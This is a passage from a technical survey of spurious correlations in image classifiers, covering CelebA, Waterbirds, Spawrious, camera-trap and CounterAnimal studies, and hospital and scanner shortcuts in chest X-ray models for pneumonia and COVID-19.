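Sagawa and colleagues set up a companion task using CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces with labelled attributes. The network classifies a person's hair as blond or dark, and the cue is the person's gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 (0.85%) show blond men. With Waterbirds, the researchers had made more examples of the rare combinations for testing, but they couldn't do that here because CelebA consists of ordinary photographs.

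The cue also works differently, because gender predicts hair color much better for men than for women. According to *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), 44% of the training images show women who are not blond, 41% men who are not blond, 14% blond women and 1% blond men. Only about a quarter of the women are blond, so a network that answered "blond" for every woman would usually be wrong. But about 98% of the men are not blond, so the network can classify men very well without looking at their hair, while it needs to look at women's hair to classify them well.

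With standard settings, ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. As with Waterbirds, the network had fitted the rare group almost perfectly, with 99.9% training accuracy. The strong weight penalty raised the average to 95.8% but lowered the worst-group accuracy to 37.8%.

Not every model fails on this task. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* left CelebA out of its experiments because CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, was no less accurate on blond men.

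The gender label in CelebA is an outside annotator's choice between "male" and "female". In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) argue that the CelebA task reinforces a view of gender that could harm people who don't fit it, and that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark.

### Criticisms of Waterbirds

The most obvious criticism of Waterbirds is that its images are fake. A mallard on land is a legitimate input for a bird classifier, but it is much harder to argue that an albatross in a bamboo forest is one. Waterbirds is therefore good evidence that networks rely on backgrounds, but weaker evidence of how often this would matter for real bird photographs.

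In return, the composites give researchers an unusual amount of control. Bell and colleagues took advantage of this to study why the task is difficult. They trained one network normally and another with extra weight on the small groups, then compared how well the two explained the correct answers for the worst group in the test set:

K = log [ P(correct labels of the worst group | reweighted network) / P(correct labels of the worst group | ordinary network) ]

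A high K means that the spurious correlation is a large part of the difficulty. Bell and colleagues found that K rose when they added noise to the birds or strengthened the correlation between bird and background, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. We would expect this if the network relies on the bird and the background according to how useful each one is. Such a clean experiment would be hard to run on ordinary photographs.

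A second limitation is that researchers already know the cue. The dataset labels each background only as land or water, so worst-group accuracy would not reveal reliance on another cue, such as a bird's pose. Developers with a new dataset usually have to discover the cue first, and Waterbirds doesn't test whether they can.

The balanced validation set also makes the task easier by giving a steadier measure of accuracy on rare groups. If its roughly 1,200 images followed the training proportions, only about 14 would show waterbirds on land, and a single mistake would change the accuracy on that group by 7 points. The balanced set has roughly 140 such images. Sagawa and colleagues wanted to compare training methods under stable conditions, and they warn that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. The balanced set even helps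 somewhat when a developer chooses settings by overall validation accuracy, because half of its images show rare combinations.

The data also contains mistakes. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found in *MaskTune* that some of the scenes from Places already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" might also show a waterbird. They also found landbirds labelled as waterbirds, which they attributed to similar species names. After they removed the images whose backgrounds contained birds and corrected the wrong labels, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%.

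Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues compare this with the 60% in the original paper, but they did not retrain a network on the uncorrected images under their own settings, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the corrections. Given Roder and Schweighofer's 74.9%, differences in training could account for much of the gap.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) may show how the labels went wrong. It sorts the same 200 species into water and land birds for a related dataset. Its waterbirds include the eastern towhee, the western meadowlark and the western wood pewee, none of which is a seabird or waterfowl. All three names contain the letters "tern", which appear in none of the landbird names, so the errors probably came from a text search for terns.

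The original Waterbirds probably has the same error. If these three species count as waterbirds, then 46 of the 200 species do, or 23.0%, close to the 23.2% of training images labelled "waterbird". Without them, the share would be 21.5%. With this error, a network that recognised every bird perfectly would lose about 6 or 7 points of worst-group accuracy, because its correct answers on three of the 46 species would count as wrong. This is enough to distort comparisons between good methods, but it can't explain the 40 points that the standard network lost.

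Other labels depend on how the dataset defines its classes. Kingfishers, for example, are labeled landbirds because they are neither seabirds nor waterfowl, although a photographer might reasonably expect to find one by a river.

Bell and colleagues also checked whether Waterbirds is useful for ranking methods. They required a good benchmark to produce unequal accuracy across groups under ordinary training, give different methods different scores, and agree most with other benchmarks that have a similar K. Waterbirds met all three requirements. It tied for the highest score on the third with Citybirds, a copy the researchers made with urban and rural backgrounds. Some of that agreement may reflect how alike the two datasets are.

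However, a high rank on Waterbirds does not guarantee a high rank elsewhere. In published results for 22 methods, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. The disagreement with NICO++ is less alarming than it sounds, because spurious correlations don't seem to be what makes NICO++ hard (its K is −0.47, compared with 1.32 for Waterbirds). But a developer who chooses a method because it did best on Waterbirds is assuming that their own problem resembles Waterbirds, and Bell and colleagues recommend measuring K to check this.

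### Harder versions and current use

The simplest way to make Waterbirds harder is to remove the 240 rare images from the training set. When Roder and Schweighofer did this, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell from 74.9% to 33.4%, and the plain average on the balanced test set fell from 93.6% to 68.4%. They report plain averages because the original weighting makes little sense when the training and test sets contain different groups. If the network got all the usual pairings right, the original weighting would have turned that 68.4% into about 97%.

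Spawrious, a benchmark from 2023, uses computer-generated images of four dog breeds in six settings, such as desert, jungle and snow. In its "one-to-one" version, 90% of the training images of each breed have that breed's own background, and the other 10% have a background that all the breeds share. The test images combine breeds and backgrounds that never appeared together in training. In the "many-to-many" version, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds in training and the other two share another pair. The test swaps the pairs, so a model that relies on the background narrows the answer down to the wrong two breeds.

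Each version has three levels of difficulty. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, ordinary training had these worst-group accuracies:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 89.1% | 34.5% | 71.7% |
| Many-to-many | 81.1% | 50.7% | 51.3% |

The names of the levels don't reliably indicate difficulty, since "medium" was harder than "hard" in the one-to-one version. Both easy levels were easier than Waterbirds. The advantages of Spawrious are that it has 24 combinations of breed and background, compared with four in Waterbirds, and that it tests networks on combinations they have never seen.

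Roder and Schweighofer's dataset, Spurious Vehicles, proved much harder. It shows sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes, with the same kind of swap as many-to-many Spawrious. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 37.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 9.5%. Training methods that separate the vehicles from their backgrounds did far better, so it is possible to tell the vehicles apart.

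Researchers still used the original Waterbirds in 2026, often for purposes its makers did not have in mind. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) treats the waterbirds on land as a separate "target domain", new data that a model must adapt to without labelled examples. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, use Waterbirds and CelebA to test ways of removing a concept from a network's internal representation of an image, and to check whether the removal also damages the network's performance on images that never contained the concept. Both datasets suit this because the relevant properties are already labelled.

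Wang and colleagues built their dataset, Waterbird-Edit, from the unaltered CUB photographs. They used a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to record whether there was water in each background. The dataset tests methods for correcting individual mistakes in such models. They collected 500 photographs that one model had assigned to the wrong habitat, corrected the model on those photographs, and then tested it on others of the same species.

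The researchers selected photographs that a model had got wrong, which reversed the usual correlation. Only 18 of the 125 photographs with water in the background showed waterbirds, so in this collection water was a sign of a landbird. After the researchers corrected the model by ordinary fine-tuning, it got 98.5% of landbirds on water right but only 60.9% of waterbirds on water. The model did worst on this normally common pairing, which was rare in the collection. Another editing method did worst on landbirds on water, at 67.7%, so the reversed correlation does not explain every failure.

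## Animals photographed where they are seldom seen

Ordinary animal photographs contain unplanned correlations like the one built into Waterbirds. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, illustrated this with cows, a year before Arjovsky and colleagues published their thought experiment. They ran three photographs through Clarifai, a commercial service that suggests labels for images. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For another beach scene, its most specific label for the animal was "mammal".

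Three photographs prove very little, and "beach" was a correct label. The main experiment was much larger.

### Camera traps

A camera trap is a camera that biologists leave outdoors, where heat or movement triggers it. All pictures from the same camera have nearly the same background, and no photographer decides what to include. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, showing 15 classes of animal, such as coyotes and bobcats, or no animal.

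They trained on ten of the cameras, tested on nine others and used the last one to choose settings. At the ten training cameras, they trained on pictures from even-numbered days and tested on pictures from odd-numbered days. The odd days therefore served as an ordinary held-out test, and the nine new cameras as an external one. The model was a standard image network that had already learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its error rates on pictures that contained an animal were:

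| | Cameras seen in training | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so the mix probably doesn't explain the difference. But it varied a lot from camera to camera, which makes the background a useful cue. If one camera photographs mostly coyotes, a network can learn to treat the rocks in that camera's view as a sign of a coyote.

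Cropping cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate at new cameras was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. A rectangular crop leaves some background around the animal, and a new site can also change the camera model, the lighting and the angle. In one failure, the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that classifiers fail in new places than that the background is always the cause.

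The networks were better at finding animals than at naming them. Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which draw a box around each animal. The detectors' score fell only from about 77% to 71% at new cameras, and the difference almost disappeared when they could use several frames from the same burst.

More pictures from the same cameras did not help much. In separate runs on images cropped to the animal, accuracy at new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

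According to *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019), most earlier researchers had trained and tested at the same camera locations, so they would have missed the problem. In Beery and colleagues' data, accuracy on whole images was 81% at the camera locations used for training and 59% at new ones. The team deliberately stayed within one region to keep the species the same. *WildIng* (2026) goes beyond one region by combining their photographs with camera-trap images from the African savanna.

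### Cutting photographs apart

A new camera site changes many things at once. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background by editing ImageNet photographs. They sorted the photographs into nine broad classes, including dogs, birds, insects and vehicles, and used an algorithm to trace the main object in each. They then pasted the objects onto backgrounds from other photographs. To make background-only images, they covered the object's bounding box with strips copied from its surroundings.

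Networks trained only on backgrounds classified about 40–50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from the size of the covered area, which roughly indicates the object's size. A network trained only on objects against plain black still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly.

The next table shows the accuracy of two models built on ResNet-50, the network design Sagawa and colleagues used for Waterbirds. One was trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on the photographs in the nine classes.

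| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The effect of a misleading background is the difference between the second and third rows, which is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Comparing the third row with the original photographs would give a difference of 20 points for the first network, but about 14 of those points are lost even when the new background comes from the right class, so cutting and pasting evidently makes images harder to recognise whatever the background.

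Across all the networks tested, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6–14 points after training on all of ImageNet and by 13–22 points after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why the networks trained on all of ImageNet lost less accuracy. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

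They also searched for the most misleading backgrounds, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made the network predict the background's class. That figure depends on searching many backgrounds for each object, but some single backgrounds misled a network on many objects. One, taken from an insect photograph, caused a network to classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

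According to the paper's abstract, more accurate models tend to depend on backgrounds less. The weakest of the ImageNet-trained networks scored 15.7% on backgrounds alone and lost 13.6 points when the backgrounds were random. The strongest scored 20.6% on backgrounds alone but lost only 7.8 points. It extracted more information from the background but lost less accuracy when the background was random, presumably because it had improved even more at recognising the objects. The trend is not perfectly smooth, since a network in the middle of the range had the smallest loss, 6.0 points.

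### CounterAnimal

CounterAnimal tests for the same weakness with unedited photographs. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for CLIP models, which learn to match images to captions. A CLIP model classifies a photograph by comparing it with 1,000 captions, each made of "A photo of" and an ImageNet class name, and picking the closest match.

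The photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. Wang and colleagues downloaded 300 to 800 for each animal and discarded those in which the animal was largely hidden or took up too little of the picture. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and ended up with 45 classes, each with an "easy" and a "hard" background. One CLIP model had these accuracies:

| Animal | Easy background | Hard background |
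|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow, 97.6% | Grass, 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water, 93.6% | Earth, 68.9% |
| Vulture | Sky, 87.8% | Tree, 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth, 56.9% | Human hand, 17.0% |

Wang and colleagues ran this same CLIP model on the photographs, kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, and called the background with the highest accuracy easy and the one with the lowest hard. They did not choose the backgrounds by how common they were, although people often describe them as common and uncommon. For scorpions, the easy background is indoors and the hard one is outdoors, which is not an unusual place for a scorpion.

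This procedure is biased towards finding a drop. The dataset has 13,100 photographs in 90 groups, or about 146 per group. Suppose a model's true accuracy on an animal is 70% whatever the background. On 146 photographs, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 3.8 points. With four backgrounds, measured accuracy would be about 8 points higher on the best than on the worst on average, which is enough to get the animal into the dataset.

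Chance can't explain most of the 30-point average drop for the model that selected the groups, but it probably makes that drop look somewhat larger than it is. Models that played no part in the selection give a fairer estimate:

| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32, LAION-400M data (selected the groups) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32, OpenAI data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
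| CLIP, ViT-L/14, OpenAI data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14, DataComp data | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ImageNet classifier, ViT-B/32 | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ImageNet classifier, ConvNext-L | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

(ViT-B/32, ViT-L/14 and ConvNext-L are network designs, and ViT-L/14 is much larger than ViT-B/32.)

Every model that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard photographs. The drop was usually smaller for larger CLIP models and for those trained on carefully filtered data such as DataComp. Adding data alone did little to reduce it. For one mid-sized design, going from 400 million to 2 billion training images reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points.

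Testing other models does not fully remove the selection problem, because they are all tested on the same photographs. If the hard group for some animal happened to contain more awkward poses, every model would do worse on it. A new set of photographs with the same animals and backgrounds would be a better check.

The animals' appearance also changes with their surroundings. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans, whose easy background is snow and hard background is grass, are white in winter and mostly brown in summer. Polar bears stay white, so they better isolate the effect of the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) avoids this problem by editing the same set of backgrounds into photographs of 33 classes, though editing has its own side effects, as the cut-up ImageNet pictures show.

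Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet classifiers are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP models. With the ViT-B/32 design, accuracy dropped 15.5 points for the ImageNet classifier and 23.5 for OpenAI's CLIP. But they chose the test photographs using a CLIP model's mistakes, which biases the comparison against CLIP. They built CounterAnimal because they thought earlier tests, designed around the mistakes of ImageNet classifiers, were biased in CLIP's favor. Neither kind of test can show which type of model relies on backgrounds more.

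Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, used two pairs of bird species from CounterAnimal with opposite easy and hard backgrounds. Bramblings, for example, are easy to recognize on grass and hard against the sky, while bulbuls are the reverse. Each pair therefore forms four groups of species and background, like those in Waterbirds. When SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same general type as CLIP, chose between the two species without training on the task, it got 36.3% of its worst group right, below the 50% expected from guessing. This rose to 56.7% after Zaazou and Thomas trained it further on cut-out birds pasted onto random scenes.

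### When the background is good evidence

A polar bear is more likely than a brown bear to be standing on snow, so a naturalist identifying a bear in a blurred photograph has good reason to consider the background. Xiao and colleagues similarly note that people use context too, and that it may be necessary when the object is blurry or distorted.

Models benefit considerably from the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) erased the objects from ImageNet photographs and filled in the holes. Six representative models named the exact class from the background alone 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. Moving objects from their natural surroundings to plain backgrounds lowered accuracy by 12–16 percentage points, though the pasting itself probably caused some of the drop.

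Probability theory gives a way to work out how much weight the background deserves. In the earlier collection of 1,000 photographs, sand is 19 times as common behind a camel as behind a cow (475 photographs against 25). For an animal on sand, and assuming that each species looks the same on either ground,

odds of cow to camel = (strength of the evidence from the animal) × 1/19

If the animal is clearly visible and looks 1,000 times more like a cow than a camel, the odds are 1,000/19, or about 53 to 1 in favour of a cow, despite the sand. If the animal is a distant blur that looks only three times more like a cow, the odds are 3/19, and "camel" is the better answer. A classifier that weighed the evidence this way would use the background in poor photographs, but the background would rarely change its answer when the animal was clearly visible.

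By that standard, a 27-point drop for polar bears on grass is far too large, since Wang and colleagues had removed the photographs in which the animal was hard to see. But poor recognition of bears could also cause a large drop. A network that recognises bears badly gets little information from the animal even in a sharp photograph, as the naturalist does from a blurred one, so the weight it gives the snow may be about right. Better recognition would fix this without any special treatment of backgrounds, which is consistent with the smaller drops of the larger CLIP models.

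Bersch and colleagues found signs of both problems. They pasted objects onto backgrounds that were more or less related to them. In all 35 models they tested, including CLIP, accuracy was 9–19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related. They then examined one model that divides an image into small patches. In some of its mistakes, many patches pointed to the correct object, so the model had the information but failed to use it. In most of the extra errors on unrelated backgrounds, however, few patches identified the object.

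The factor of 19 also comes from one collection of photographs, and it is useful only where animals and terrain occur together in the same way as in that collection. Snow probably makes a polar bear more likely than a brown bear in most places. The rocks in front of a camera trap may make a coyote more likely at that camera, but they don't help predict which animals appear in the next valley.

Biologists set up camera traps partly to find out where animals live and how that is changing. A classifier that assumes a species stays in its usual habitat will tend to miss the individuals that have moved, even if the assumption is usually correct, and the survey will make the old range look more stable than it is. Beery and colleagues note that rare and novel events are often the most important ones to detect. A classifier that judges the animal alone is better for this purpose, since a biologist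 can take the habitat into account afterwards.

Such a classifier will be less accurate on ordinary photographs. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. It scored 17.3 points higher than a normally trained network on test images with random backgrounds, but lower on the original photographs. Zaazou and Thomas likewise acknowledge that their extra training makes a model worse at recognising backgrounds. Someone sorting holiday pictures might reasonably prefer the normally trained network.

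## Medical images: hospital markers, chest drains, rulers and ink

Hospitals differ in their machines, procedures and mix of patients, and these differences leave traces in their images. A network that recognises the hospital can therefore predict the diagnosis with some accuracy, just as a network can predict "coyote" from the rocks in front of a particular camera trap.

Doctors also leave cues, such as a chest drain or ink beside a mole. These are harder to judge because doctors usually have a good reason for leaving them.

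### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems:

| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
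| Indiana University Network for Patient Care | 3,807 | 1.0% |

The rates differ partly because the patients were different. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling also contributed to the difference, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

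Zech and colleagues trained one network on X-rays from the NIH, one on X-rays from Mount Sinai and one on both, and kept X-rays from Indiana for external testing. They evaluated the networks by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

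| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did clearly worse at the other training hospital, losing 0.055 and 0.085. Their losses in Indiana were not statistically significant, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate loss reliably.

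The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when each hospital's X-rays were tested separately. This is possible because AUC is based on comparing pairs of X-rays, and the combined test includes pairs from different hospitals. Going by the overall disease rates, about 92% of its pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of its other X-rays came from the NIH. So in roughly 0.92 × 0.80 = 73% of the pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of these pairs right without using the lungs. Zech and colleagues tested that rule and found an AUC of 0.861, higher than any of their networks achieved within a single hospital.

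The same inflation makes the network look more useful in practice than it is. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test so that the network caught 95% of pneumonia cases, then measured its specificity, the share of X-rays without the disease that it correctly cleared. The specificity was 70.6% on the combined test and 23.0% in Indiana. It was also only 23.4% on the NIH's X-rays alone, so the combined test overstated the network's specificity even at a hospital that supplied training data.

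Pooling the data wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score of the three in Indiana.

### From a metal token to a diagnosis

A network can use the rule based on hospitals because it can detect where an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. It relied partly on the small metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. These tokens often differ between hospitals.

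Ordinary training can teach a network to treat a hospital's token as evidence of pneumonia, even though the token contains no information about the patient's lungs. About 34% of the training images with Mount Sinai's token have the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% of those with the NIH's token. A network lowers its average loss if it starts from the rate for the token in the image and then adjusts for the lungs. The corresponding odds, 0.342/0.658 = 0.52 and 0.012/0.988 = 0.012, differ by a factor of about 43.

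Now suppose a patient's X-ray has a faint shadow that is five times as common with pneumonia as without it:

- With Mount Sinai's token, the odds are 5 × 0.52 = 2.6, a probability of 72%.
- With the NIH's token, the odds are 5 × 0.012 = 0.06, a probability of about 6%.

The network can diagnose pneumonia in one patient and clear another with identical lungs because it adjusts its prediction for the hospital. This adjustment improves the average result on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It fails most often for pneumonia patients at the NIH, a rare combination that makes up 0.9% of the two hospitals' X-rays. At a third hospital, the adjustment has no basis. If the tokens there look like Mount Sinai's, the network will diagnose pneumonia too often, and if they look like the NIH's, it will miss cases.

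Zech and colleagues tested whether differences in disease rates have this effect. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC at the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
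| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks did better at the training hospitals when the rates were more unequal. Their scores in Indiana fell, though each has a margin of error of about 0.09. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, but it doesn't establish how much they relied on the token in particular.

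Covering up the tokens would probably not stop a network from identifying the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions, and their network could identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence from 36 of them individually, on average. The regions are not fully independent, because a network's later layers combine information from neighbouring parts of the image. The researchers suggest that differences in scanning procedure, image processing or file compression could be responsible.

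Developing a network for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rates in the two groups were 41.1% and 32.8%, respectively. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand.

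### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, developers who wanted to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays had few positive images, and often took these from one collection and the negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined detectors trained on such data. Janizek calls this arrangement "worst-case confounding". The source of the image plays the same role as the weather in the tank story. The confounding is stronger than at Zech's hospitals, where the source changed the odds of disease by a factor of 43, because here the source completely determines whether an image is positive.

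The researchers first had to rebuild the detectors. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that developers tended to publish directions for making a model instead of the model itself, and that randomness in training means the same directions can produce many different models. The team therefore designed one representative model, varied it slightly, and audited hundreds of versions.

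The detectors did very well on held-out images from the original collection. Their accuracy fell by half on an external collection, according to the Allen School (2021), the three researchers' computer science school at the University of Washington. The team then trained detectors on the second collection, which seemed less likely to contain such an easy cue because its images all came from one region. Those detectors lost a similar amount of accuracy on outside data.

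The team used several methods to look for the cue, because a drop in accuracy does not identify it. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. The patient's position was another cue. The team also trained networks to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. The detectors usually misclassified the altered images, so the alterations must have included features that the detectors used. Finally, the team swapped the written text between a positive and a negative X-ray and found that the detectors' predictions depended on it. This last test is the most convincing because it changes the suspected cue without changing the lungs.

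Changing the data made a large difference, but changing the network's design made little. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. This matters because a dataset with worst-case confounding contains no rare combinations. Janizek points out that existing methods for weakening a spurious correlation don't work when the correlation is perfect.

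These detectors probably harmed few patients, if any. DeGrave thought their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for treatment or only for research.

Better collections of images are possible. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to search a dataset for particular cues. Using these networks, the researchers found that sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three collections may still contain shortcuts that the researchers didn't search for.

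### Losses at new hospitals

Reported losses in performance on outside data vary widely. Zech and colleagues cite a large study of eye disease in which the AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 across outside hospital systems. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a COVID-19 model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset.

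A model can also lose accuracy within a single institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran until January 2022. A shortcut might explain the drop, but so might changes in the disease, its treatment or who came to hospital.

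No single figure can describe how much accuracy a medical model loses at a new site. In Zech's experiment with altered disease rates, which used the same hospitals and network design throughout, the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana was 0.007 with equal rates and 0.258 with the most unequal ones. A loss measured for one model is therefore little help in predicting another's, unless site and disease are linked in similar ways in their training data.

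A model can even score higher on external data than on internal data. Zech and colleagues give the example of a model trained on messy labels and then tested on clear cases that a physician selected. A good external score may reflect an easier test and could hide a shortcut.

### Signatures of individual scanners

Models can also use cues much less visible than a metal token. *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* of photoacoustic imaging, which combines light and ultrasound to show blood vessels. The images came from four devices in two studies of peripheral artery disease. Networks identified which device took each image with 100% accuracy, even though some of the devices were the same model. When the device was correlated with whether the patient was healthy or ill, networks trained to detect the disease used the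 device as a shortcut.

Four devices are too few to show how common the problem is. But if machines of the same model leave different traces, a hospital can't rule out this shortcut by buying identical equipment. It would be safer to scan healthy and ill patients on every machine.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied similar traces in everyday photographs. They randomly assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 combinations of JPEG compression settings, then made several versions of the training set, varying how many images were recompressed with their own class's settings. As the link between class and compression grew stronger, the networks did better on test images with the same link and worse on the original test images. The networks also encoded more information about the make of camera, although the researchers had changed only the compression.

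Such links also arise without anyone deliberately creating them. In a large collection of captioned images from the web, photographs about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three subsets of this collection, all the same size. The networks trained on the subset with the weakest links between topics and camera settings were best at recognising what the images showed.

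Developers increasingly build medical systems on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The results on photographs suggest that a medical foundation model could also learn scanner signatures, especially if images of different diseases come from different hospitals. This is an inference, and direct tests on medical foundation models would be much better evidence. Remedies that work on photographs may not work on medical images. Blurring the training photographs made the networks less sensitive to image processing with little loss of performance, but blurring an X-ray could remove faint details that a radiologist needs.

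Scanner effects are also easy to miss in an audit. The standard audit compares a model's accuracy across recorded categories of patient. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this cannot detect failures caused by image properties missing from the clinical records.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Hospitals take more X-rays while the drain is in place, and many datasets still label these as positive examples.

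*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which test images showed drains, and found them in 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung.

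| Collapsed lungs | AUC | Share of positive answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 0.87 | |

The AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same negative X-rays, the overall AUC would be 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.91. They may have calculated the figures from slightly different sets of images. The discrepancy is much smaller than the gap between the two groups' AUCs.

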